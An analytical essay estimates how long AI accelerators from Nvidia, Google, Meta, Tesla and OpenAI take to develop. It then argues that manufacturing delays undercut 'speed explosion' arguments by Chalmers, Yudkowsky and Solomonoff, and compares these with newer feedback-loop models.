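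Nvidia does not seem to have said publicly how long it spends developing an accelerator. One clue is how early a chip appears on the company's roadmap.

| Architecture | First on a public roadmap | Volume shipments | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | April 2021, as "Ampere Next" | October 2022 | 18 |
| Blackwell | April 2021, as "Ampere Next Next" | About December 2024 | 44 |
| Rubin | June 2024 | About September 2026 | 27 |
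| Feynman | March 2025 | 2028 (planned) | 33 or more |

The figures for Hopper and Rubin are almost certainly too low, because Nvidia must have been well into both designs when it put them on the roadmap. Blackwell's 44 months could be too long, because "Ampere Next Next" may have been only a name and a date in April 2021, with no engineers assigned to it.

Rubin's later dates are firmer. In August 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had taped out six new chips for the Rubin generation. By the end of October, it had the first samples back in its laboratories. Rubin began shipping in volume about 13 months after tape-out. Huang held up a finished Blackwell chip on stage in March 2024, so Nvidia had working silicon at least nine months before Blackwell shipped in volume.

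The time before tape-out is harder to establish. PC Gamer quotes an Nvidia speaker who wanted to shorten this period and called design verification the "long pole" in it, meaning the task that holds up the rest. If Nvidia's design cycle takes the two or three years that Cutress gave and ends at tape-out, the 13 months bring the total to about three to four years. This agrees with the estimates for AMD and Apple, but Cutress's figure, which makes up most of the total, wasn't about Nvidia.

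Nvidia must also be developing several generations at once. It had taped out Rubin's six chips by August 2025, about a month after the first Blackwell Ultra racks reached customers. Designing those chips takes much longer than a month, so engineers must have been working on Rubin while others finished Blackwell Ultra, and probably while others were still finishing Blackwell.

Huang gave a longer list in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the spring of 2026. According to Patel's *Jensen Huang*, Nvidia would launch Rubin that year, Rubin Ultra the next and Feynman the year after, followed by a product whose name Huang had not yet announced. If engineers were working on all four unreleased generations, a yearly interval would imply a development time of 4 × 12, or 48 months. But Huang was promising customers a launch every year, not describing how Nvidia's engineers were assigned.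 Work on the fourth may hardly have begun, and two of the four are probably refreshes.

Three to four years therefore seems a reasonable estimate for developing a new architecture. That is at least twice the eighteen months that Rumelt gave for each of Nvidia's three teams in the 1990s, when chips were far simpler.

Nvidia's CPUs show how a shorter release interval can be mistaken for faster development. Nvidia plans to sell Feynman with a new CPU called Rosa, the successor to Vera, which is paired with Rubin. Tom's Hardware concluded that Nvidia had "shortened its CPU development cycle from four years to two", probably by adding a design team. An extra team would explain the closer launch dates even if each CPU took as long to develop as before. According to the article, Nvidia's new pace matches that of AMD and Intel, which release new microarchitectures every couple of years, though Intel,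 at least, needed about five years to develop each of its own.

### Dating a chip by its features

A chip's features are a less certain guide to when its development began. Hopper has a "transformer engine", named after the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. The engine speeds up a transformer's arithmetic by doing much of it with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and software determines where the lower precision is safe.

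Researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017. Nvidia announced Hopper in March 2022 and shipped it that October, 64 months after the paper. That is too long an estimate of development time, because few people in 2017 expected transformers to take over the field. Google's BERT, a language model that convinced many researchers of the transformer's value, came out in October 2018, 48 months before Hopper shipped. OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 came out in May 2020, only 29 months before. Estimates therefore range from about two and a half years to more than five, depending on the starting point.

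Ampere shipped 35 months after the transformer paper without a Transformer Engine, but this is limited evidence about development time. Nvidia may have settled the design before it saw the need, or seen the need and decided the circuits weren't worth the space. Low-precision arithmetic also speeds up other kinds of neural network, so Nvidia might have put 8-bit circuits into Hopper anyway and named them after transformers later.

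It is similarly hard to tell which new architecture Nvidia first defined after ChatGPT's release. Blackwell shipped in volume 25 months after that release and had been on the roadmap since 2021, so Nvidia certainly started it before ChatGPT. Rubin shipped 46 months after ChatGPT. With a development time of three to four years, Nvidia would have begun defining it between September 2022 and September 2023. Rubin is therefore probably the first, but Nvidia could have begun defining it a couple of months before ChatGPT's release. It is much safer to say that Nvidia defined Feynman after ChatGPT, because Feynman is due more than five years after it.

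Blackwell's successor was defined after ChatGPT's release but not necessarily because of it, since Nvidia would have needed a new chip at about that time even if ChatGPT had failed. Nvidia could also change chips already in development. For Blackwell Ultra, engineers doubled the speed of a calculation that transformers use heavily and gave up most of the chip's high-precision arithmetic, which scientists need but language models don't. Blackwell Ultra shipped 32 months after ChatGPT. A refresh may therefore reflect changes in the market a year or more sooner than a new architecture can.

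Nvidia can also respond more quickly by using a design that another company has already worked on. Around Christmas 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, a startup whose chips produce a model's output with very little delay. Nvidia also took on Groq's team and planned to ship a combined system later in 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had started working with Groq perhaps six months before the deal, and had been thinking for two or three years about splitting the work of running a model between different kinds of hardware. The development time is therefore less than a year if counted from the deal, or about three years if counted from when Nvidia began thinking about the split. Neither figure includes the years Groq had spent on its own chip.

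### The Blackwell correction

Blackwell was the first new architecture after Nvidia announced the yearly rhythm, and it was late. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Huang said shipments would start in the quarter ending in July and increase in the one ending in October. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said on the earnings call that Blackwell was "in full production".

That August, Nvidia disclosed that it had changed one of the Blackwell GPU's masks to improve yield. Huang later said that the chips worked but that a design flaw had left too few good ones on each wafer. He said the mistake was entirely Nvidia's, not TSMC's. Because the chip already worked, engineers did not have to change its functions.

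In the quarter ending in October, Nvidia shipped about 13,000 samples. Volume shipments followed in the next quarter and brought in $11 billion. The correction therefore delayed the increase in shipments by about three months, roughly the time of one extra pass through a factory. A flaw in the logic could have caused a much longer delay, because engineers would have had to find it, fix it and repeat much of the verification.

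The H200, a refresh of the H100, gave Nvidia a new chip to sell while Blackwell was late. Its sales rose to more than $10 billion in the October quarter. Intel's 14 nm refreshes had served the same purpose for much longer.

Nvidia also had trouble with a new kind of system it introduced with Blackwell, NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs in one rack so closely that software can treat them almost as a single processor. When Stratechery's interviewer asked Huang about reports of difficult training runs on Blackwell, he said the challenge was "100% NVLink 72", referring to the links between the GPUs, and called it "backbreaking work". He had thanked his audience of customers and suppliers that day because "we tortured everybody".

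### Suppliers on the same schedule

Each GPU package contains stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, and designers build the GPU's connections for a particular generation of HBM. If that generation is late, Nvidia cannot ship the finished GPU until it arrives. An old network can also limit the benefit of a new GPU. When a model runs on thousands of GPUs, they constantly exchange results, and faster GPUs on an old network spend more of their time waiting. Nvidia therefore moved its networking products to a yearly interval as well, according to CRN, and its 2023 slide shows their speed doubling at each step, from 400 to 800 to 1,600 gigabits a second.

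The more new parts a system needs at once, the harder it is to deliver on time. The Rubin generation has six new chips. If each had a 95% chance of being ready on time, and the chances were independent, the chance of all six being ready on time would be about 74%. Possible delays in memory, cooling and the rack would reduce it further. The risks aren't actually independent, since one problem at TSMC could delay several chips together.

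Nvidia seems to have learned from Blackwell to change fewer things at once. With Blackwell, it introduced a new architecture and a new rack, Oberon, at the same time. For Blackwell Ultra it kept the rack and revised the chip, and for Rubin it put a new architecture into a rack of the same basic design. It plans to introduce the next rack, Kyber, with Rubin Ultra, whose architecture should be familiar by then. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* notes that Nvidia's 2026 roadmap shows how both racks evolve alongside the chips. Nvidia has not described this approach as a rule, but it resembles Intel's tick-tock, with racks in place of process nodes.

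Nvidia's suppliers also need more than a year's notice. Huang told Patel that adding capacity for making chips was a "2-3 year problem", and so was adding capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging a GPU with its memory. To add either kind of capacity in time for Rubin Ultra in 2027, suppliers would have had to start expanding in 2024 or 2025, before Rubin had shipped and perhaps before it had taped out. Huang said Nvidia now tries to deal with shortages "years in advance", for example by investing in Lumentum and Coherent, which make parts for sending data between chips as light.

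Huang presented two or three years as reassuringly short, since it meant that no bottleneck would last. Patel replied that other guests had told him the opposite. Even if Huang is right, two or three years is a long time for a company that launches a product every year. Nvidia has to persuade suppliers to build for untested chips, which it does partly by promising to pay. Patel put its purchase commitments at almost $100 billion. By November 2026 they had reached $390 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), though the two totals may not cover exactly the same things.

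Customers have to plan ahead too. Kyber racks will need up to 600 kilowatts each, several times as much as Oberon, and a company building a data center has to design its power supply and cooling years before the racks arrive. At a trade show in 2025, Huang said that an infrastructure company needs "five-year roadmaps", as quoted by the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* similarly says that data center customers need to know what to expect from the next generation. This is one reason Nvidia, unlike Apple, announces its chips years before it can sell them.

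Feynman will tie Nvidia more closely to its suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware, it will use stacked dies and custom high-bandwidth memory. A memory maker can normally sell the same product to several chip companies, and a chip company can buy from whichever maker is ready. A custom design takes away some of that flexibility for both and makes a delay at one supplier harder to work around. Intel had the same problem with delays to its 10 nm process, because it had designed its cores so closely around that process.

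### Rubin in late 2026 and the reports about Rubin Ultra

Nvidia began volume shipments of Rubin in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, meeting its March 2025 promise of a release in the second half of 2026. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026) reports that racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. The rack is now called Vera Rubin NVL72, but in 2025 Nvidia called it NVL144 because it counted the two dies in each of the 72 GPU packages separately.

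Nvidia calls Rubin's production ramp the fastest in its history, but it has not published the number of racks. It described the H200 in 2024 and Blackwell in early 2025 in much the same words. The claim is easy to believe in dollar terms, because Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, compared with $11 billion for Blackwell. Rubin started more slowly as a share of Nvidia's data center revenue, at about 19% against Blackwell's 31%, and most of what Nvidia sold in Rubin's first quarter was still the previous generation.

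Nvidia's January announcement that Rubin was in "full production" came about eight months before the middle of that quarter. Nvidia used the same phrase for Blackwell about seven months before volume shipments, and before it disclosed the flaw. The phrase probably means that the factories have started making the chips, not that customers can get them in large numbers.

The next product, Rubin Ultra, is in more doubt. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, July 2026) described rumours that Nvidia had delayed the Kyber NVL144 racks intended for it from 2027 to 2028. (Here, 144 is the number of GPU packages.) Nvidia replied that "our roadmap is intact", and Huang promised large quantities of Rubin, but according to Shilov, Huang did not address the rumours about Kyber.

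In November, Kress repeated in Nvidia's quarterly results announcement that the roadmap was "on track". She was by then also interim chief executive, because Huang had resigned the week before, as Revell reported in *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation* (2026). Her statement did not mention Kyber or Rubin Ultra either.

The rumours and the denials could both be true. If the Rubin Ultra chip is ready in 2027 and only the new Kyber rack is late, Nvidia could sell the chip in an Oberon rack and keep its yearly interval. Customers would get the new GPU on time but would have to wait for the larger system that links 144 of them. If the chip had to wait for Kyber, at least 16 months would pass between Rubin and Rubin Ultra, which would then arrive in the same year as Feynman. Nvidia might then skip most of the refresh, as Apple did with the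 M4 Ultra. In either case, the interval between new architectures would not change unless Feynman also depends on Kyber and the rack is still not working by then.

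## Custom AI chips announced at yearly or shorter intervals

Some of Nvidia's customers also design their own AI chips, and several have announced new ones at least as often as Nvidia does. Google introduced its last two generations a year apart, Meta says it can ship a chip every six months, and Elon Musk has set Tesla a target of 12 months between chips, later shortened to nine. The table uses N = L / C to show how many programs a company would need in progress at each interval.

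| Release interval | If each chip takes 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 months | 2.7 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 6 months | 4 | 6 | 8 |

These numbers apply when every release is a new chip with its own full development program. A company can do much less work if its releases share most of their design.

### Google's TPUs

Google designed its first TPU (tensor processing unit) more than a decade ago and is now on the eighth generation, so new generations have come about a year and a half apart on average. The latest interval was shorter. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports that Google announced the seventh generation, Ironwood, at its 2025 cloud conference and the eighth at the 2026 conference in April. The eighth generation has one chip for training models, the TPU 8t, and another for inference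 (running trained models), the TPU 8i.

Those 12 months separate two announcements. Google does not give a development time, but Amin Vahdat, its chief technologist for AI infrastructure, wrote in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that hardware takes much longer to develop than software and that Google had anticipated the growing demand for inference "several years ago". If "several" means at least three, Google has at least three generations in progress. It may have twice as many chip programs, since the latest generation has two chips, though these share some features. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* mentions faster links between chips and support for 4-bit numbers.

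In November 2026 Google added two more eighth-generation systems, the TPU 8i Max and the TPU 8tx. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports four new TPU systems in a single year, but Google does not seem to have designed four separate chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*, the 8i Max puts two chips on one package, and the 8tx replaces Google's own host processors, the CPUs that feed data to the accelerators, with AMD's. At three years per design, releasing a separate chip every three months would require 12 programs in progress at once.

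Google had promised that the 8t and 8i would be generally available later in 2026. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon". The newest TPU outside customers could rent was Ironwood, which Google had announced 19 months earlier. Google may use a new TPU in its own data centers before renting it out, so rental dates could make its programs look slower than they are.

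### Meta's chip every six months

Meta develops its MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) chips with Broadcom, a chip company that helps other firms turn their designs into silicon. In March 2026, Meta announced the MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500. Meta (2026) said the industry typically launches a new AI chip every one to two years, whereas it could release one "every six months or less".

The six months is the interval between releases, but The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs* reported it as a "development cycle". Meta's engineers write in *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) that designers have to base a chip on the work they expect it to do, and that it often reaches production two years later. If each chip takes two years, releasing one every six months requires four chips in development at once. Meta had three announced chips still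 to deploy at the time, and may well have been working on others.

The MTIA 300 may have taken longer than two years. Meta first optimized it for models that rank posts and recommend content, which were its main AI workload "before GenAI took off". If GenAI took off in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Meta chose the chip's purpose about three years before production. This estimate is rough because Meta doesn't date the change more precisely.

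Meta has yet to show that it can keep up a six-month interval. Meta (2024) presented the previous generation in April 2024, and 23 months later only one of the four new chips, the MTIA 300, was in production. Meta had finished testing the 400 in its laboratories and was preparing to deploy it. It planned to mass-deploy the 450 in early 2027 and the 500 during that year. Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) reported that all four were due by the end of 2027. If Meta uses all of that time, the last three chips will arrive about seven months apart on average.

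### How parts of a chip can take turns

Meta builds its newer accelerators from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that work together in one package. Some do the computing and others handle networking. Engineers can revise one chiplet and keep the rest, and they can choose a suitable process node for each.

Suppose a chip has three replaceable parts, and each takes 18 months to redesign. The company staggers the redesigns by six months and starts redesigning each part again as soon as its previous redesign is finished.

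| Ships at the end of month | Compute | Memory connection | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | **Version 2** | Version 1 | Version 1 |
| 24 | Version 2 | **Version 2** | Version 1 |
| 30 | Version 2 | Version 2 | **Version 2** |
| 36 | **Version 3** | Version 2 | Version 2 |

Customers get a new chip every six months, although each new part takes 18 months to develop. In Rumelt's account, Nvidia achieved the same interval in the 1990s by having three teams each design a whole chip. The custom-chip company instead redesigns each part only once every 18 months, so in that time it does roughly the design work of one whole chip, plus the work of fitting old and new parts together.

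However, new ideas don't reach customers any sooner. An idea for the compute part takes 27 months on average, including the wait for that part's next redesign. It would take the same time at a company where one team redesigns the whole chip every 18 months.

Meta's plan is less orderly, because it often changes several parts at once. The MTIA 300 has one compute chiplet and the 400 has two. For the 450, Meta doubled the memory bandwidth and changed the arithmetic circuits. The 500 has four smaller compute chiplets and an additional chiplet that connects it to the host processor. According to xpu.pub, the 300's computing architecture resembles that of Meta's earlier chips, so Meta seems to be revising a familiar design rather than starting again each time. Meta also uses the same chassis, rack and network for the 400, 450 and 500, which saves time after the chips come back from the factory.

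Meta says it can upgrade a chiplet "in months rather than years". That would shorten development, at least for those chiplets, and it is plausible because a small revision leaves less to design and check. But the revised chiplet still has to go through manufacture, testing and a production ramp. If the MTIA 450 needs about 13 months for these steps, as Rubin did, Meta must have taped it out around the beginning of 2026, before the 400 had reached its data centers. The 500 would then be the earliest chip that could use what Meta learns from running the 400 at scale, and a later chip is more likely.

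### Tesla's 12 months and nine months

Tesla designs chips for its cars and robots. In a November 2025 post on X, Elon Musk said that Tesla's cars were using the AI4 chip, AI5 was close to tape-out and work on AI6 was starting (Invezz, 2025). He aimed to bring a new design into volume production every 12 months, a release interval that Outlook Business' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Confirms AI5 Chip Design Nears Completion* calls a cadence.

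In January 2026 Musk wrote that AI5 was "almost done", that AI6 was in its early stages, and that AI7, AI8 and AI9 would follow. He was now "aiming for a 9-month design cycle", as quoted by EVMagz. The nine months could be the interval between chips, shortened from the 12-month target, or the time engineers spend designing one chip. Electrek called nine months unheard of for a major architectural overhaul and advised readers to be very skeptical of the figure.

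Both readings could be right if one team designs the chips one after another, spending nine months on each and so finishing a design every nine months. Adding 13 months after tape-out, as for Rubin, gives a development time of 22 months, with two or three programs in progress at once. Musk described two programs, one nearly designed and one just begun, which fits this arrangement. If each chip takes three years instead, Tesla would need four programs in progress to release one every nine months.

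Tesla also has to satisfy car-safety rules. ClubAlfa's *AI chip, Tesla’s insane plan to outpace AMD and Nvidia* argues that a nine-month cycle is realistic only if the later chips are incremental. TeslaMagz's *Musk sets aggressive 9‑month cycle for Tesla’s next AI chips* suggests that a shared architecture could reduce the engineering work. Tesla's approach would then be similar to Meta's, and AI7 to AI9 might be closer to refreshes than to new designs.

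Musk later said AI5 had reached tape-out. In early 2026, Tesla expected samples that year and volume production afterwards. Neither target can be tested until both AI5 and AI6 are in volume production.

### OpenAI's first chip

A company making its first chip has no earlier chips in development, so the wait for that chip shows the development time directly. A recent example is OpenAI's Jalapeño, an inference chip developed with Broadcom. Months in the table run from July 2024 because the start date is known only as mid-2024.

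| Date | Stage | Months from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the team and designing the chip | 0 |
| About February 2025 | Start of the nine months that OpenAI counts | 7 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 16 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI announces that samples are running in its laboratory | 23 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI is still qualifying the chip for production | 25 |
| End of 2026 | First deployment planned | 29 |
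| 2027 | Larger deployment planned | 30 or more |

*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) measures development from the first hiring and gives about 16 months from then to tape-out. *OpenAI’s Jalapeño* (Peddie) dates the tape-out to November 2025.

OpenAI (2026) gave a much shorter figure in its June announcement, saying that it and Broadcom had taken Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months. It believes this is the fastest such cycle for an advanced high-performance chip, and credits part of the speed to its own AI models. The nine months are consistent with the 16 if OpenAI started counting only after its team had formed and decided what to build, perhaps in February 2025. But a summary at the top of the same announcement describes nine months "from design to production", which is wrong if production means making chips for use. OpenAI said two months later, in *Jalapeño’s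 first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), that it was still carrying out production qualification.

The time from the first hiring to the first planned deployment is about two and a half years, and volume shipment will come later. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected a limited number of systems in 2026 and greater capacity in 2027, so the development time may be closer to three years. OpenAI (2025) had already set the second half of 2026 as the target for the first racks when it announced the partnership in October 2025, a month before tape-out. In December 2026 it was still negotiating where to put about 300 megawatts of the chips, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*.

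OpenAI expected to need about 13 months between tape-out and first deployment, about as long as Nvidia needed to take Rubin from tape-out to volume production. Even if the nine months of design were a record, they would be less than half of the 22 months from the start of that design work to first deployment.

The wait also changed which Nvidia systems Jalapeño competes with. OpenAI found that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak throughput. Shan and colleagues call this comparison somewhat unfair, because Nvidia was already starting to ship the newer Rubin while OpenAI had only engineering samples. Peddie reports that Jalapeño also beats Rubin's published efficiency figures from July 2026, but Nvidia's engineers can keep improving Rubin's software while OpenAI prepares its chip for deployment.

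OpenAI's later chips may take less time to develop than Jalapeño, its first, because it won't have to hire a team from nothing again. But Jalapeño's two and a half years is probably less than a newcomer would need alone, because OpenAI relied on Broadcom's experience and existing networking technology. Jalapeño is only for inference, so OpenAI will still depend on Nvidia and others to train its models.

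Jalapeño also shows that dating the start of a chip's development from an unexpected event can overestimate its development time. Assuming that OpenAI began work when ChatGPT was released gives just over four years to first deployment. The actual time is about two and a half years, because OpenAI started the program some 20 months after the release.

OpenAI's development time will be harder to infer from its release dates from now on. By August 2026 the company was "deep in development" on a second generation, and a third was "taking shape". With three programs in progress, each taking 29 months, it could release a chip about every ten months without developing any of them faster than the first. If the third is only an early plan, two programs would give an interval of about 15 months.

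According to Axios, Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking to start its own chip design effort. If it began that month and took as long as OpenAI did, it would deploy its first chip in early 2029.

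## Arguments that AI will speed up its own hardware, and the delay they assume

OpenAI gave its own AI models some of the credit for the speed of Jalapeño's design, and the chip will run OpenAI's models. If AI keeps getting better at designing chips, each round of AI helping to design the chips it runs on might be quicker than the last. The oldest argument for this speedup is a short calculation, but it uses the time between doublings of computer speed instead of the time an improvement takes to reach working chips.

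### Two years, one year, six months

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes a "speed explosion", in which AI speeds up its own hardware. He supposes that processing speed doubles every two years and that AI with human-level ability takes over designing new processors. After two years the AI runs on chips that are twice as fast, so it does the next two years' work in one. The next doubling takes six months, and the one after that takes three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to four years, so speed would double infinitely many times within that time.

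Chalmers took this version from a 1996 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defended it that year on the Extropians mailing list. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested there that each improvement in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that the designers would not have to get smarter, because "recursive Moore's Law" was enough. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021. By 2010 he had marked the essay obsolete and, according to Chalmers, no longer endorsed the argument from hardware trends.

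Chalmers traces the argument back to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts from the price of computing, which he thought halved every four years, and lets the number of artificial researchers grow instead of their speed. He wrote two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, in units where R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices. Solomonoff set A to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double x every four years.

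In the first equation, the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper, and in the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. For any positive R, c becomes infinite after a finite time. Solomonoff estimated the cost of hardware equal to a human brain at $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then and about $100 million forty years later. If $10 million a year is spent from that point, R is 0.1 and c becomes infinite about 11 years later.

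Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he instead expected a community about a hundred times larger within those 11 years. He was least sure that computing costs would keep falling. Past declines had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

Chalmers noted that the laws of physics rule out endless doubling, though he thought speeds far beyond human ones were probably possible. He distrusted dates for human-level AI based on hardware trends because he thought software was a bigger obstacle than hardware. He also noted that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, such as energy.

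Chalmers did not list manufacturing time among the obstacles, but it barely affects his main conclusion. He argued for an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, and he treated the speed explosion as a separate idea that works well with it. He also allowed decades for AI to go from slightly better than humans to superintelligence. A few years per chip would fit easily into that period, but not into Yudkowsky's four years.

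In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later answer to his critics, Chalmers argued that greater speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project did in five years. If such a being did this only by thinking faster, ten weeks from tape-out to first silicon would seem to it like 30 million years.

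### A rate in place of a delay

The problem is easiest to see in the opening lines of Yudkowsky's essay. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes them. In the first line, computing speed doubles every two years. In the second, it doubles every two years "of work", and in the third, every two subjective years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. The second and third lines add an assumption about what causes the trend described in the first.

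In a reply with the same subject line, Hanson (1996) asked Yudkowsky for a more detailed argument that computer power doubles every two subjective years. Kitchen (1996), another member of the list, thought it probably didn't, because designers already relied on computers to simulate circuits, route wires and check their work, and there were many more designers than a few decades earlier. Each doubling therefore had not taken the same amount of work. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to keep chips doubling at a steady interval, perhaps a shorter one.

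Later estimates suggest that progress could accelerate even though each doubling takes more work. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines r as the number of times a technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles. If AI does the research and r is above 1, progress accelerates because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one needs.

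For hardware, they start from r = 5, measured in computing power per dollar. They reduce this to 3 by counting only the thinking, which they take to be 60% of the research inputs. They then double it because better chips also allow companies to train more capable AI. Because the easy improvements are running out, they cut the result to about 4. They reduce it again to account for experts who believe today's chip technology is approaching its limits, but still think r is comfortably above 1. They put the chance that this loop would accelerate on its own at very roughly 65%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

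*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites similar evidence but describes doubling investment as increasing computing power fivefold. This seems to be a slip, because the article also gives figures showing that investment grew 18-fold from 1971 to 2011 while the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold. Computing power therefore doubled nearly five times for each doubling of investment, which is an increase of more than 25-fold.

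These estimates are a fairly good answer to Kitchen, but they give progress only as a rate, which, as with Intel's tocks, doesn't show how long each chip takes to develop.

Suppose a company launches a chip every two years, each twice as fast as the last, and each chip takes four years to develop. At year 0, AI takes over all the development work, at first working no faster than people. Each new chip then speeds up the work on all the chips still in development. The table gives dates in years after year 0.

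| Chip | Begun, at human pace | Ships, at human pace | Begun, if every stage speeds up | Ships, if every stage speeds up | Development time, if every stage speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 4 years |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 years |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3.5 | 18 months |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 3.75 | 9 months |

The first chip ships after two years, and the next three follow at intervals of one year, six months and three months, as Yudkowsky said. So the argument still holds when programs overlap, provided that every stage speeds up in proportion to the AI's thinking.

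That speedup has to include the factory. If the last year of a four-year program at human pace is mostly manufacture, testing and production ramp, chip 3 would have to get through these stages in three months and chip 4 in six weeks. These stages now take about a year, as they did for Rubin, and a faster designer can do little to shorten the time in the factory.

No law of physics requires chip manufacturing to take months. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, points out that fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number within days. The paper acknowledges that machines may not be able to make general-purpose chips that quickly. A much faster process would also probably need new equipment, which suppliers would first have to build and install. The physical stages could therefore speed up eventually, but probably later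 than design.

As long as chips take about a year to get from tape-out to volume launch, the argument fails once each pass is down to about a year. No chip could help design a successor that reached customers in volume much less than a year later, however fast the AI worked. The company could still launch a chip every month by running more programs at once. But each chip would have taped out about a year before its launch, so the chips launched during that year could not have contributed to its design.

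Solomonoff's equations contain the same assumption, because in them research done today lowers today's price. If an improvement instead took four years to reach the machines on sale, the fall in price would depend on the size of the community four years earlier. The price would still halve every four years as long as the community stayed the same size, so the past trend, which Solomonoff used to choose A, can't show how long the delay is.

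The delay slows the community's growth. With R = 0.1, the community takes about 17 years instead of 11 to become 100 times its original size. Growth still keeps accelerating, but the community never reaches the infinite size it reaches in Solomonoff's model, because its rate of improvement at any moment depends on its size four years earlier, which is finite. The same is true for any fixed delay, even a week.

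### Models with explicit delays

More recent writers account for the delays. Forethought separates the software feedback loop from two hardware loops, one for better chips and one for more of them.

| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each pass | Chance of accelerating on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, training methods and data | About three months to train a new model, less for fine-tuning | About 50% |
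| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes chip-making machines | Months to bring new technology into factories, many months to make the chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | All the work of building and running chip factories | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

The loops with the longest delays are also the most likely to accelerate. The percentages depend on the returns to more research or more robots, not on how soon those returns arrive, so a loop with high returns can still start slowly. Forethought describes one scenario in which AI, robots and factories together drive progress at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 at first, because of the delays, and progress becomes extremely fast only later.

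Forethought also argues that a loop doesn't have to move at the speed of its slowest part. It expects AI to automate the quickest parts first, and the resulting progress to help shorten the slower ones. Some of the slowest parts, such as basic research into materials, may also matter less to overall progress than chip design and better machines do.

The chip technology loop combines work with very different delays. When ASML improves its machines, it has to build the new ones and chipmakers have to install them before production can begin. But Forethought says it is "often possible to start printing the new chip designs without delay".

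This remark covers only the short wait between finishing a chip design and starting to manufacture it. The wait begins with a finished design because AI has already automated the design work in this loop. The remark leaves out fabrication, correction and the production ramp, so it doesn't mean that a better design could be in use almost at once. Forethought allows for these stages elsewhere, when it gives "many months" for making a stock of new chips.

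The word "often" matters even for this short part. The claim is reasonable for a design that suits an existing process, once the masks are ready, but not for one that needs a new node, as Intel found at 10 nm, or a new generation of memory. Capacity may also be short, and Jensen Huang thought adding more took two or three years. A new design could go into production earlier by replacing an older one in the same factory, but then the number of chips would grow no faster.

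The new chips would also take time to make up much of the world's AI computing. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of AI chips made each year roughly doubles. At that rate, chips twice as fast as the old ones would supply half of all AI computing after about seven months, if every factory switched to them on the same day, deliveries continued without a break, and owners kept using all their old chips. A real switch would take longer because companies keep buying the previous generation for some time, as they did in Rubin's first quarter.

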